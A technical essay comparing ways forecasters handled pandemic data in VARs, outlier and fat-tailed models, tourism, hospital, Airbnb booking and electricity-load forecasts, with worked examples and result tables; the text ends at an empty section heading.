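Economists usually forecast such series together with a VAR, but one series that depends on its own previous value is enough to show the problem. Suppose that monthly growth, measured from its average, has a standard deviation of 1, and that on average half of each month's growth carries over into the next month. Least squares estimates this carry-over as

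$$\hat\pi = \frac{\sum y_t\,y_{t-1}}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}.$$

After 400 normal months, the estimate is about 200/400, or 0.5. Growth then falls to −70 in one month and rebounds to +20 in the next. The rebound adds −70 × 20 = −1,400 to the numerator and 4,900 to the denominator, so the estimate becomes −1,200/5,300, or −0.23. Least squares weights each month by the square of its predictor, so the month after the crash counts for more than the 33 years before the crash.

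That weight can be useful. If growth had gone from −70 to −35, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5 and become far more precise. A huge shock is excellent evidence about the dependence if the economy responds to it as it does to small ones. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) thought it was too early to tell whether the economy was responding that way.

Lenza and Primiceri estimated a monthly VAR of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices on data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated the last three of the 378 months, March to May 2020, as ordinary data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew explosively over time instead of fading, and they judged the results meaningless. Carriero and colleagues had a similar problem with a VAR of 16 US series that assumed constant noise variance. With data through April 2020, its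 median forecast of payroll growth in May was about −136% at an annual rate, or a further fall of roughly 11% in that month, but payrolls rose.

### Leaving the months out, or scaling the noise

In 2020, Schorfheide and Song proposed ignoring the pandemic months when estimating the coefficients. The estimation sample ends in February 2020, but the forecast still starts from the latest data.

Lenza and Primiceri keep the months and assume that the noise in them was larger. Their model is

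$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $y_t$ is the list of series, the $B$s are the coefficients and $s_t$ multiplies the size of the noise. Before March 2020 $s_t$ equals 1. March, April and May each get their own value, estimated from the data, and the most likely values were about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing both sides of the equation by $s_t$ turns the problem back into an ordinary regression, in which April's squared error has a weight of 1/4,900. Leaving a month out is the same as setting its $s_t$ to infinity, and treating it as ordinary data is the same as setting $s_t$ to 1.

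After May the extra noise fades:

$$s_{\text{May}+k} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^{k},$$

where $k$ counts the months since May. Lenza and Primiceri start from the assumption that $\rho$ is about 0.8, so that the excess shrinks by a fifth each month. From 20 in May, the multiplier then falls to 16 in June, 5 in December and 2.3 a year after May.

The table applies the three treatments to the invented series, which has just rebounded to +20. The scaled version uses multipliers of 70 for the crash, 20 for the rebound and 16 for the month being forecast.

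| Treatment of the two extreme months | Estimated carry-over | Forecast for next month | Standard deviation of next month's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | −0.23 | −4.5 | 3.7 |
| Left out | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| Kept, with scaled noise | 0.48 | 9.5 | 14 |

Leaving the months out and scaling their noise give almost the same coefficient and the same forecast, but the stated uncertainty differs by a factor of about 16. Lenza and Primiceri found the same pattern in the real data. Their estimated responses to a rise in unemployment were very similar whether they scaled the noise or left out the three months. They then forecast employment, consumption and prices, assuming that unemployment would follow the published consensus forecast and fall to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. The central forecasts were broadly alike, although consumption rebounded faster with scaled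 noise. The forecast ranges were much narrower without the pandemic months, and Lenza and Primiceri thought the ranges for consumption in the first months were too narrow to be believed.

The coefficients describe how the series move together, and the 375 earlier months contain plenty of evidence of this. But a forecast range also depends on how noisy the next few months will be, and the calm months before 2020 are poor evidence about the months just after a collapse. A forecaster who drops the pandemic data implicitly assumes that June 2020 will be as quiet as an average month since 1988.

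This argument is incomplete because Lenza and Primiceri did not compare either set of ranges with what happened next. Their data ended in May 2020, so their estimate of how fast the noise fades came entirely from their starting assumption, and they warned that a second wave might require a different pattern. They also used one multiplier for all series, although prices moved much less than employment.

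### Models that find the outliers themselves

Lenza and Primiceri could mark the date of the shock by hand because the start of the pandemic was known. Carriero and colleagues wanted a method that also works for outliers at unknown dates, so they let the size of the noise in each series change from month to month. In the basic version, called stochastic volatility, the logarithm of the noise variance follows a random walk. The best guess for next month's noise level is then this month's, so a jump in April 2020 widens the forecast ranges for every later month.

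Most economic outliers are brief, so the team added a second multiplier for each series. It equals 1 in most months, but with a small estimated probability it takes a value between 2 and 20 for that month only. Their preferred version also gives the noise fat tails, meaning that it follows a t-distribution, under which extreme errors are rare but not absurd. Under a t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, an observation whose error is $e$ standard units has the weight

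$$\frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + e^2}$$

in the estimation. Carriero and colleagues estimated $\nu$ at about 3 for half their series. An error of 1 then has a weight of 1, an error of 10 has a weight of 0.04 and an error of 70 has a weight of 0.0008. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021) used fat-tailed errors in a VAR for the euro area. According to Carriero and colleagues, they found that the pandemic data can shift the coefficients and that fat tails bring some benefits. Fat tails alone, however, treat each month's error as a separate draw, so a huge error in April does not widen the range for May.

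Decision trees can isolate the outliers in another way. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) replaces a VAR's linear equations with sums of trees, which split the data into groups and give each group its own estimate. A tree can put the pandemic months on their own branch without changing the rest. The model's estimates of current GDP growth were better than a linear VAR's, particularly around the pandemic.

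For point forecasts, any of Carriero and colleagues' treatments was enough. After the April 2020 data, the median forecast for May payrolls was −17.8% at an annual rate with stochastic volatility alone and −20.1% with the outlier multiplier and fat tails added. Both had the wrong sign, but each implied a monthly fall of less than 2%, not 11%. When the team re-estimated the models month by month into 2021, most coefficients hardly changed except in the constant-variance model. Over forecasts from 1975 to 2017, the models that allowed for outliers in different ways had RMSEs within 4% of one another.

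The ranges differed much more. In the spring of 2020, plain stochastic volatility typically gave even wider ranges than the constant-variance model. The outlier multiplier and fat tails narrowed them, because the estimates attributed most of April's jump to a one-month event. Before 2020, the extra flexibility reduced accuracy at long horizons. Two years ahead, the constant-variance model's forecast distributions were often 20% to 25% more accurate than those from plain stochastic volatility, and allowing for outliers recovered up to 15%.

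### What discarding the data does to the stated risk

Carriero and colleagues also tested discarding extreme data. They treated a value as missing if it lay more than five interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data), and let the model fill it in. This changes the forecast's starting point as well as the coefficients. In the invented series, a forecast made right after the crash is −35 if the forecaster excludes the −70 only from the estimation. It is close to zero if the forecaster treats the −70 as missing, because the model then starts from a filled-in value near the average.

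A dummy variable for each pandemic month has a similar effect on the coefficients. The dummy equals 1 in that month and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient can match the month's error exactly, which leaves no error for the other coefficients to explain. Both methods gave central forecasts broadly similar to those of the outlier models at longer horizons. Their forecast ranges were mostly narrower than those of the outlier models, and the ranges with dummies were the narrowest.

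To see which ranges were more realistic, the team scored each model by the probability it had assigned, one month ahead, to what then happened. From March 2020 to February 2021, the model with the outlier multiplier scored best. The version that treated outliers as missing scored about 950 log points below plain stochastic volatility, which means it repeatedly assigned almost no probability to the actual outcomes. Lenza and Primiceri's argument lacked this kind of comparison with outcomes. However, the comparison covers only twelve months, and the score penalizes misses in the tails very heavily. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the missing-data version came second only to plain stochastic volatility, so discarding outliers did little harm in that period.

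Four years after the first lockdowns, there was still no standard way to treat pandemic data. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) describes a database for economic research. Its users can either keep all 2020 and 2021 figures for real activity, such as industrial production, or treat them as missing and fill them in from prices and financial data. The paper argues against treating the pandemic as a set of separate outliers, because that could discard information about the economy.

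### Adding the virus as a predictor

The methods so far treat the pandemic as unusually large noise. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, treats it as a new cause that economic data before 2020 did not contain. She uses US counts of new hospital admissions, cases or deaths, written $V_t$, and works with their growth, $v_t = \log(V_t/V_{t-1})$. In one of the four versions she compares, the regression for each economic series is

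$$X_t = d + \beta_0 v_t + \beta_1 v_{t-1} + \beta_2 v_{t-2} + x_t ,$$

fitted to the months from March to December 2020. The remainder $x_t$ is the series with the virus's estimated effect removed, and Ng estimates her economic models on it.

Without any adjustment, an index that summarises real activity across more than a hundred series was 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with 4 in the 2008 financial crisis. After standard outlier adjustments, the March 2020 value was still 13 standard deviations away.

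When she removed the virus's effect, or included it in the VAR as an outside influence, the responses to economic shocks were similar in size and shape to those estimated before 2020. The responses to a COVID shock were much larger but shorter-lived. She also found that economic uncertainty was still high at the end of 2020, although activity had recovered. This supports Lenza and Primiceri's view that the months after the collapse were not ordinary.

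The correction relies on very little data, because this regression fits four coefficients to ten months, and the enormous growth in cases at the outbreak dominates those months. The version shown above attributes a 14.6% fall in payroll employment in April 2020 to the virus, almost the whole fall. Another version assigns April's movements to economic causes, so it attributes none of the fall to the virus. Ng reports that the choice between such versions strongly affects the estimated responses, though not her broad findings on uncertainty. When the virus counts account for nearly all of a month's movement, the method comes close to dropping that month.

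The correction also assumes that the economy does not affect the virus. Ng finds that her data support this, but a follow-up, *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021), notes that removing the virus's effect beforehand rules out such feedback and could be restrictive. For example, reopening restaurants may raise infections. Forecasting the economy this way also requires a forecast of the virus, and a similar requirement limited the use of mobility data in load models.

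### How often the ranges held in the G7 economies

Forecast ranges can also come directly from past forecast errors, without a model of the noise. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) build ranges around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. The half-width of their 80% interval is the third-largest of the last eleven absolute errors for the same country and horizon.

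This rule keeps the shock in the data but limits its influence. If ten errors are 1 percentage point and one is 10, the third-largest error is still 1, so the interval does not change. The same would be true if the large error were 20. An interval proportional to the RMSE would more than triple in width, because the RMSE rises from 1 to 3.2.

The intervals covered close to the intended share of outcomes over 2013 to 2023 as a whole, but not over 2020 to 2023. The table compares the share of outcomes inside the 80% intervals with the share for a small VAR of growth and inflation. The VAR's noise has a constant variance, and Becker and colleagues re-estimated the model on all the data to date, including the pandemic quarters.

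| Forecast made in | GDP growth: IMF-based | GDP growth: VAR | Inflation: IMF-based | Inflation: VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring of the year before | 40% | 44% | 24% | 80% |
| Autumn of the year before | 36% | 60% | 36% | 76% |
| Spring of the same year | 56% | 68% | 40% | 84% |
| Autumn of the same year | 44% | 32% | 64% | 56% |

No treatment of the pandemic data could have produced full coverage of GDP growth. Each percentage is based on 25 country-years, seven of them from 2020, and a forecast made in 2019 would have needed an unreasonably wide range to include that year's collapse. Coverage above 72% was therefore practically impossible in the first two rows. Becker and colleagues call the analysis illustrative because choosing a period for its extreme events makes reasonable forecasts look bad.

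Widening the ranges also raises coverage. The team's main measure, the interval score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for each outcome that falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. The IMF-based ranges for GDP growth scored better than the VAR's at three of the four horizons, although the IMF-based ranges covered fewer outcomes at most of them.

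For inflation, the VAR did better at every horizon except the shortest. The IMF-based ranges were already narrow and adjusted slowly when inflation surged. Growth errors were extreme in 2020 but moderate afterwards, so a rule that barely reacted to one bad year worked well for growth. It worked badly for inflation because large errors continued. Whether to use the errors from a shock to set the next year's range therefore depends on whether large errors will continue, which the forecaster does not know when the first one occurs.

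### Visitors to Australia and pedestrians in Melbourne

Businesses that use simpler models also have to decide whether to keep data from the shock. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) compared several strategies on monthly visitor arrivals to Australia, which fell almost to zero when the borders closed in March 2020. The paper forecast the next twelve months at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022.

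Exponential smoothing, which follows recent data closely, missed the recovery at the start of 2022 but caught up by 2023. Its forecast ranges were wide. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar point out that a highly adaptive method loses the seasonal pattern from before the interruption. The strategy works best when forecasters don't expect the old pattern to return.

An intervention model keeps all the data and adds predictors that describe the interruption. One such model had a lower level for the closure and a steady climb for the reopening. Its forecasts were good for 2021. They were very bad for 2022, because the model had to estimate the climb from only three months of data. The model used the logarithm of arrivals, so a steady climb meant a constant growth rate. If arrivals had doubled in each of those three months and then stopped growing, a model that continued the doubling for another ten months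 would end with a forecast about a thousand times too high.

The other strategies discard the data from March 2020 to October 2022. One sets those months to missing, and another replaces them with averages of the same months in the three preceding years. Under these strategies, forecasts made while the borders were closed show what might have happened without the pandemic, so their errors should not count as failures. For 2023, with two months of observed data after the gap, forecasts from the missing-data strategy were much better, but their ranges were too narrow. Replacing the months with averages made the ranges narrower still, because the model was fitted to the averages as if they were observations.

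That effect can be large when a series' level moves by a random step each month. If the step has a standard deviation of 1 and the 22 months to the end of 2021 are missing, the next month is 23 steps from the last real observation, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{23}$, or 4.8. If the gap is filled in, the model treats the latest level as known and gives a standard deviation of 1.

The second dataset was the daily number of pedestrians in Melbourne, averaged over 25 sensors, with weekly forecasts through 2020 and 2021. The city had six lockdowns, which lasted from 5 to 111 days. An ARIMA model with no information about the lockdowns adapted within a day or two of each new one, except the first, when it needed weeks. Adding a dummy for the lockdown periods improved the forecasts a little, but the dummy failed around the first lockdown because people had stayed away before the official start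 and were slow to return. Australia's tourism data included only one closure, whereas each lockdown in Melbourne added data for estimating the dummy's effect. These are the most favourable conditions for keeping data from the shock and labelling it.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar plot these results but do not tabulate the errors. They argue that one cannot choose between the strategies on accuracy alone, because some do not try to forecast the interruption. They also describe giving the disrupted months less weight, similar to Lenza and Primiceri's approach, but they did not test this because forecasting software rarely allows it.

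### Airbnb's gradual break

A dummy for a whole period assumes that the change happened all at once. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) tests a model at Airbnb in which the change is gradual. The model forecasts how far ahead guests book, measured as the shares of bookings for the same month, the next month and so on up to nine months or more. These shares must add up to one, so a shock that raises some must lower others.

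The model keeps the pandemic data and adds a shift of $\Delta\,w_t\,v$ to a transformed version of the shares. The vector $v$ sets which shares gain and which lose, and $\Delta$ sets by how much. The gate $w_t$ is 0 until February 2020 and then rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, with timing and steepness estimated from the data. The dummy version lets each share shift by its own amount, but the full shift happens in March 2020. The baseline has no term for the break.

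Katz refitted all three models for four world regions, using data up to each month from July 2020 to January 2021. The error in the table is the Aitchison distance, which compares the ratios between the forecast shares with the ratios between the actual shares. The second figure in each cell is the coverage of the 80% intervals.

| Forecast horizon | No break term | Dummy | Gradual break |
|---|---|---|---|
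| 1 month (28 forecasts) | 1.209, 53.6% | 0.932, 66.1% | 0.921, 79.6% |
| 3 months (20 forecasts) | 1.196, 39.0% | 0.910, 57.5% | 0.947, 75.0% |
| 6 months (8 forecasts) | 1.067, 43.8% | 0.664, 56.3% | 0.768, 75.0% |

One month ahead, the gradual-break model cut the error by 24% compared with the baseline, and the dummy cut it by 23%. At longer horizons the dummy was more accurate. The gradual-break model had better intervals. Its 80% intervals contained the actual value close to 80% of the time one month ahead and 75% of the time at longer horizons.

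Katz attributes the better coverage to the gate, which carries uncertainty about the transition into the forecast. But the gradual model, unlike the dummy model, also has a term that lets the spread of outcomes change after the break. Because the models differ in both features, comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the gate. Lenza and Primiceri's results suggest that the spread term may have mattered on its own.

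Katz's post on the company's blog, *What COVID did to our forecasting models*, is more critical of dummies. He writes that they fitted the past but failed on new data because the pandemic was a series of different shocks, each of which would need its own dummy. But in the paper, a single dummy forecast new data almost as well as the gradual break did. The post gives the reduction in error as 31% in its text and 24% in its table caption, and the paper's figures match the caption.

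A second test in the paper used the distribution of stay lengths in three regions. The share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fell back, which the gradual model could not follow because its gate can only rise. One month ahead, the dummy's error was 0.212 and its 80% intervals covered 83.0% of outcomes, compared with 0.247 and 85.7% for the gradual model and 0.341 and 66.7% for the baseline. The dummy was therefore at least as good as the gradual model on both error and coverage. Katz recommends the gradual model when the change is likely to keep moving in one direction and reliable intervals matter most, and the dummy when the change may reverse.

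## Did pre-pandemic models work again once restrictions ended?

Suppose a lockdown lowers a country's electricity load by 6 GW at any given temperature. If all 6 GW return when restrictions end, the break was temporary, and a model trained before 2020 becomes accurate again without retraining. If none return, the break is lasting, and the old model's forecasts stay 6 GW too high. Many real changes reverse only partly. If 4 GW return, the old model's forecasts are 2 GW too high, while those of a model fitted only to the lockdown are 4 GW too low. If a share $r$ of a change of size $\Delta$ has reversed, the old model is off by $(1-r)\Delta$ and the lockdown model by $r\Delta$, so the old model is more accurate once more than half of the change has reversed.

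The direct test is to run the unchanged model on data from after the restrictions ended. In Munich, a pre-pandemic model of deaths after surgery regained most of its accuracy within a few months. Results at a hospital in Mallorca were worse.

### Emergency visits in Mallorca

*Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (Crisafulli, del Río Mangada et al., 2026) predicts the number of patients arriving in each shift at Son Espases, the islands' largest public hospital. The study trained its models on data from December 2015 to February 2018, used the next year to choose settings, and tested on March 2019 to February 2020. It excluded March 2020 to December 2021, then applied a random forest to 2022 without retraining it.

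The random forest uses the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists, but no past arrivals, so its error is about the same for tomorrow as for next month. The team compared it with a SARIMA model, which is an ARIMA model with a weekly pattern. They fitted the SARIMA model to the previous 365 days of arrivals, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead it forecasts. The table gives the symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

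| Model and horizon | Test period | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, any horizon | 2019–20 | 9.0% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Random forest, any horizon | 2022 | 14.9% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Neural network, any horizon | 2019–20 | 9.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Support vector machine, any horizon | 2019–20 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| SARIMA, 1 day | 2019–20 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
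| SARIMA, 7 days | 2019–20 | 7.8% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| SARIMA, 14 days | 2019–20 | 8.1% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| SARIMA, 28 days | 2019–20 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 13.6% |

The random forest's error rose by 65% in the morning, 54% in the afternoon and 27% at night. The average morning error went from 15 to 24 patients. Errors in daily forecasts by age group also rose, from 8.9% to 12.3% for patients aged 15 to 54, from 10.4% to 15.3% for those aged 55 to 74, and from 14.2% to 19.9% for older patients. The night error was higher in 2022 for every set of predictors in Crisafulli and colleagues' tables, although they write that the night shift was an exception. For the version in the table above, the night increase is more than three times its standard error.

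The pandemic may not explain the whole loss, because the model was also much older in 2022. The middle of the first test period was 18 months after the training data ended, and the middle of 2022 was 52 months after. Arrivals at the hospital had been growing steadily with the population, and a random forest cannot forecast growth beyond its training data, because each forecast is an average of past outcomes. Testing an equally old model on a year before the pandemic would have shown how much ageing alone reduces accuracy, but the hospital's data do not go back far enough.

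The tourist numbers can't be the main cause of the 2022 errors, because a forest without them had almost the same errors (15.2%, 16.1% and 14.7%). They may have contributed, though, because the team estimated the 2022 values partly from the same season in 2021, when tourism was still depressed.

Forecasts were much worse on some days or weeks of 2022 than on others, which doesn't look like a simple move to a new level. The RMSE was 1.33 times the MAE, whereas it would have been about 1.16 times the MAE if morning arrivals had shifted by a constant amount, with the same scatter as before. The year began in the middle of the Omicron wave, so it was not entirely post-pandemic.

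Crisafulli and colleagues did not test SARIMA on 2022 because the preceding year fell during the pandemic. This reason is weaker for later months, because a forecast for December 2022 would have used almost only 2022 data. SARIMA follows recent arrivals, so it is the model one would most expect to have recovered. The team concludes that hospitals should retrain such models once enough new data exist.

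### The same number of bookings, for different dates

At Airbnb, the number of bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, according to Katz, but the distribution of lead times (the number of days between booking and check-in) had not. Lead times matter because the company needs to know when guests will travel as well as how much they book. Suppose guests book 1,000 nights today, and half of all nights used to be for stays within a month. The forecast for the coming month is then 500 of these nights. If that share has fallen to 40%, the correct figure is 400, and the forecast is 25% too high even though the total is right.

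The shares always add up to one, so the total can return to its old value even if the shares have changed. Airbnb therefore now makes separate forecasts of the total amount booked each day and the share that falls in each future month, then multiplies them. When a forecast is wrong, the company can see which part failed.

Katz, Savage and Coles (2025), in *Lead Times in Flux*, measure the change in the shares with the normalised L1 distance. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of nights with lead time $k$ in two periods,

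$$D = \frac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k| .$$

The distance is the share of nights in one distribution that would have to move to another lead time to match the other distribution. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. This example has only three lead times.

| Lead time | Before | After | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 30 days | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
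| 55 days | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so $D = 0.20$. The mean and median lead times are both 30 days in each period, so a forecaster who tracked only those would see no change.

The distance does not show whether lead times became shorter or longer, and it counts moving a night from 30 days to 31 as much as moving it to 300. Chance also makes it greater than zero even when the underlying distribution of lead times has not changed. If two months each have 10,000 independent bookings spread evenly over the 366 lead times in the study, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.11, compared with about 0.03 for 100,000 bookings. Part of the jump in 2020, when bookings collapsed, may therefore be noise.

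The next table shows trips to the four American cities in the study. Each figure is the year's median distance between a month and the same month of 2018, so the 2019 column shows the distance in an ordinary year.

| Trips to | Median lead time, 2018 | Median lead time, 2022 | Distance, 2019 | Distance, 2020 | Distance, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, domestic | 28 days | 30 days | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
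| Boston, domestic | 29 days | 46 days | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Miami, domestic | 24 days | 26 days | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco, domestic | 37 days | 46 days | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Austin, international | 41 days | 32 days | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Boston, international | 43 days | 54 days | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Miami, international | 43 days | 32 days | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco, international | 49 days | 48 days | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

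In the published data, the median lead time for domestic trips was longer in 2022 than in 2018 in all four cities. It was clearly shorter only for international trips to Austin and Miami. These figures do not support the simple story that guests kept booking closer to their trips than they used to. Katz's blog post illustrates that story with a chart in which long lead times stay rarer through 2022, but the chart uses synthetic data.

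The published data show that the old distribution had not fully returned by the end of 2022, though the gap varied a lot. Domestic trips to Miami were almost back to normal, but for domestic trips to Boston the gap from the 2018 pattern grew from 0.10 in 2020 to 0.13 in 2021 and 0.15 in 2022. A gap that widened as restrictions disappeared is hard to explain as a lingering effect of them, and Katz and colleagues did not try to separate the pandemic from other causes, such as local rules.

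How much such a gap affects accuracy depends on the forecast. Hotels often use the pickup method, which divides the bookings received so far by the share that normally arrives by that date. In a simulated example from the same paper, a town has 723 bookings by a date when 69% would normally have arrived, so the method predicts about 1,050. The final number is 1,200 because more guests now book late. The L1 distance between the two years' lead-time distributions is 0.22, although their medians are the same and their means differ by less than 4%.

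The distance also limits the method's error. The total increase in the shares that rose and the total decrease in the shares that fell both equal $D$, so the proportion of bookings received by any date can differ from the old one by at most $D$. The pickup forecast is off by at most $D$ divided by the old proportion. When 69% of bookings would normally have arrived, the maximum error is 22% for a distance of 0.15 and 7% for a distance of 0.05. Katz and colleagues give a tighter limit, but it assumes that the differences are spread evenly over all lead times.

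### Longer stays

The evidence for a lasting change is stronger for length of stay. *Slomads Rising* (Katz and Savage, 2025) used every American Airbnb booking of up to 180 nights made from 2019 to 2024. The last column of the table shows the share $r$ of the pandemic change that had reversed.

| Measure | January 2019 – February 2020 | March 2020 – June 2021 | July 2021 – December 2024 | Share reversed |
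|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nights per booking | 3.68 | 4.36 | 4.07 | 43% |
| Median nights per booking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Bookings of 28 nights or more | 1.43% | 2.72% | 2.04% | 53% |
| Mean length of those long stays | 59.5 nights | 55.0 nights | 59.9 nights | all |

The mean stay in the later years was slightly closer to the pandemic figure than to the 2019 figure, while the share of long stays was about equally far from both. Multiplying a perfect forecast of bookings by the 2019 mean stay would have given almost 10% too few nights.

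Nearly all of that shortfall comes from long stays. Multiplying their share of bookings by their average length shows that they contributed 0.85 nights to the mean stay before the pandemic and 1.22 after it. This increase of 0.37 nights accounts for almost all of the 0.39-night rise in the mean. In the later period, long stays made up 30% of nights but only 2% of bookings, so they have little effect on a model that counts bookings.

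Stay lengths changed less than the jump in the median suggests. Stays of less than 28 nights averaged 2.9 nights both before and after the pandemic. Because stays come in whole nights, the median can move from two to three when only a small share of bookings changes. With only 14 months of data from before March 2020, Katz and Savage also cannot separate a lasting effect of the pandemic from an existing trend towards longer stays, although a slow trend is unlikely to explain all of the sudden jump in 2020.

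A total can also return to its old value for a different reason. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (Katz, 2026) points out that guests cannot book more nights than hosts offer. If guests want 120 nights and hosts offer 100, guests can book at most 100. If guests later want 100 and hosts offer 130, the total can again be 100. A 20% rise in demand would add nothing in the first case and 20 nights in the second. The paper supports this argument with a simulation, not Airbnb's data, so it does not show how often this happened after 2020.

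### Remote work and electricity demand by hour

Total electricity demand can hide a change in the same way, because home and office use moved in opposite directions. *Changes in Electricity Use following COVID-19 Stay-at-home Behavior* (Brewer, 2023) estimates that demand in the PJM region was 2.7–3.8% below its expected level in the first months of the pandemic and 2.1–3.5% above it from June to August. These differences roughly cancelled out over March to December 2020, so the total for that period could also mislead.

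Hourly data from homes give more detail on which changes lasted. *Two years after Covid-19 first hit, the city that never sleeps* compares the weekday load of New York City apartments in April of four successive years, after adjusting for a trend.

| Weekday load in April | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Share reversed by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use, relative to 2019 | – | +11% | +9% | +7% | 36% |
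| Load at noon, relative to 2019 | – | +26% | +24% | +12% | 54% |
| Start of the morning rise | 7 am | 8 am | 7:30 am | 7 am | all |

If a forecaster had modeled each half-hour separately for these apartments, as the French load model does for the country, the unchanged 7 am model could have worked again in April 2022 while the noon model's forecasts were still too low. According to State of the Planet's *Two Years Into COVID-19, the City That Never Sleeps*, the probable cause is continued working from home. Because the noon figure had declined steadily, the recovery may have continued after 2022.

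BC Hydro (2023), British Columbia's electricity company, reported that weekday electricity use still showed a slight shift towards the pattern of spring 2020, when it peaked later in the morning and earlier in the evening. In a survey for the company, the share of people who said they slept in on weekdays rose from 12% in September 2020 to 26% in February 2023. These habits are self-reported, and the company does not say how large the shift in load was.

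Newer household data are harder to interpret because they come from around the time of the pandemic. Suppliers forecast demand from customers without smart meters using standard load profiles, which are typical daily curves. *Advancing Standard Load Profiles with Data-Driven Techniques and Recent Datasets* (2025) builds new profiles and finds a lower morning peak on workdays, which could reflect home working. A supplier that adopts them may therefore be replacing an outdated pattern with one that was partly temporary.

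Before 2020, workplace attendance hardly varied except with the calendar, so remote work may also have made it possible to estimate the effect of attendance on electricity demand. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) uses an index of how many people were at work in France from July 2019 to March 2022. Adding the index improved forecasts that already accounted for the day of the week and holidays, and its effect was largest between 6 am and 8 pm. Even among Wednesdays at 10 am, demand was higher when more people were at work. The paper mentions energy saved by remote work and economic growth as possible explanations. Because the data include the lockdowns, the effect of ordinary remote work could be smaller.

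### Are 2020 and 2021 still in the training data?

Forecasters differ in how they treat the two pandemic years. Crisafulli and colleagues left out both, except for January and February 2020. PJM estimated the models in its *Load Forecast Report* (2026) on periods that span both years. It used 2015 to 2024 for the models of homes, offices and industry, and January 2016 to August 2025 for the hourly models.

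In a ten-year window, the two pandemic years make up a fifth of the data. If load had been 3% below normal in both years and a model had no term for the difference, its estimated average level would be about 0.6% too low. This bias is small for most uses and disappears when those years leave the window. Until then, a forecaster can keep them and add an indicator for them.

PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) contains one such term. The equation for the number of residential customers includes a step that is 0 through 2020 and 1 from 2021 on. The step is permanent, so it affects every later forecast. It may not reflect the pandemic, since a change in how utilities count their customers would require the same term.

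### A pandemic assumption kept too long

A permanent step is the right choice only for a lasting break. Airbnb's cancellation forecast treated a temporary break as lasting. During the worst of the pandemic, guests cancelled at unusual times, and the company's model came to assume that this timing would continue. Katz reports that guests' behaviour returned to normal well before anyone removed the assumption. Each routine refit looked fine, and the problem was noticed only after the forecast had erred in the same direction for a long time.

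An invented example shows how a refit can hide this. Guests have booked 100 nights for next week and 100 for next month. The model assumes that guests will cancel 2% of next week's nights and 20% of next month's, but the rate for next month has fallen to 10%. It forecasts 98 and 80 nights, and the outcomes are 98 and 90. A refit that can only scale all forecasts by the same factor multiplies them by 1.05, which gives 103 and 84. The total is now within 1% of the truth, but next month's forecast is still 7% too low, and next week's, which was right before, is 5% too high.

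Katz's rule for choosing between waiting, refitting a model and changing its structure is to change the structure when forecasts stay too high or stay too low despite new data. He argues that most companies never make this choice because they refit every month or quarter by default. He also notes that changing the structure can mean removing something, which teams tend to put off because nobody sets a deadline for it.

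Rebuilding a model also carries risk. When a currency swing disrupted one of Airbnb's forecasts for a couple of months, the team first considered building a new model. Instead, they widened the priors, the ranges of values considered plausible before the model is fitted to data, and the existing model handled the swing adequately until it passed.

Katz gives no error figures for the cancellation case, and his charts of these mistakes use synthetic data, so the rule rests on one company's experience. The rule can also miss errors. In the example above, the two errors left after the refit have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the total, so a forecaster has to check each group of trips separately to find them. A more direct method is to fit the model with and without each pandemic term and compare the two versions on recent months not used to fit either. Airbnb's evidence suggests that this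 test would favor keeping a term for longer stays and dropping the old cancellation assumption.

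## Does having seen COVID-19 prepare a model for the next shock?

French electricity demand left its usual pattern again in the autumn of 2022, two and a half years after the first lockdown. The war in Ukraine and maintenance problems at nuclear power plants had driven electricity prices to a record by the end of that summer, and the authorities were asking for voluntary savings. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) removes the effects of temperature and season from French load and places breaks at 15 March 2020 and 4 October 2022. From 4 October to 1 March 2023, load averaged 10.6% below its expected level. The grid operator RTE put the winter's fall at 9%. The lockdowns were part of the training data by then, so forecasts for that winter directly test whether having seen them helped.

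### The French energy crisis

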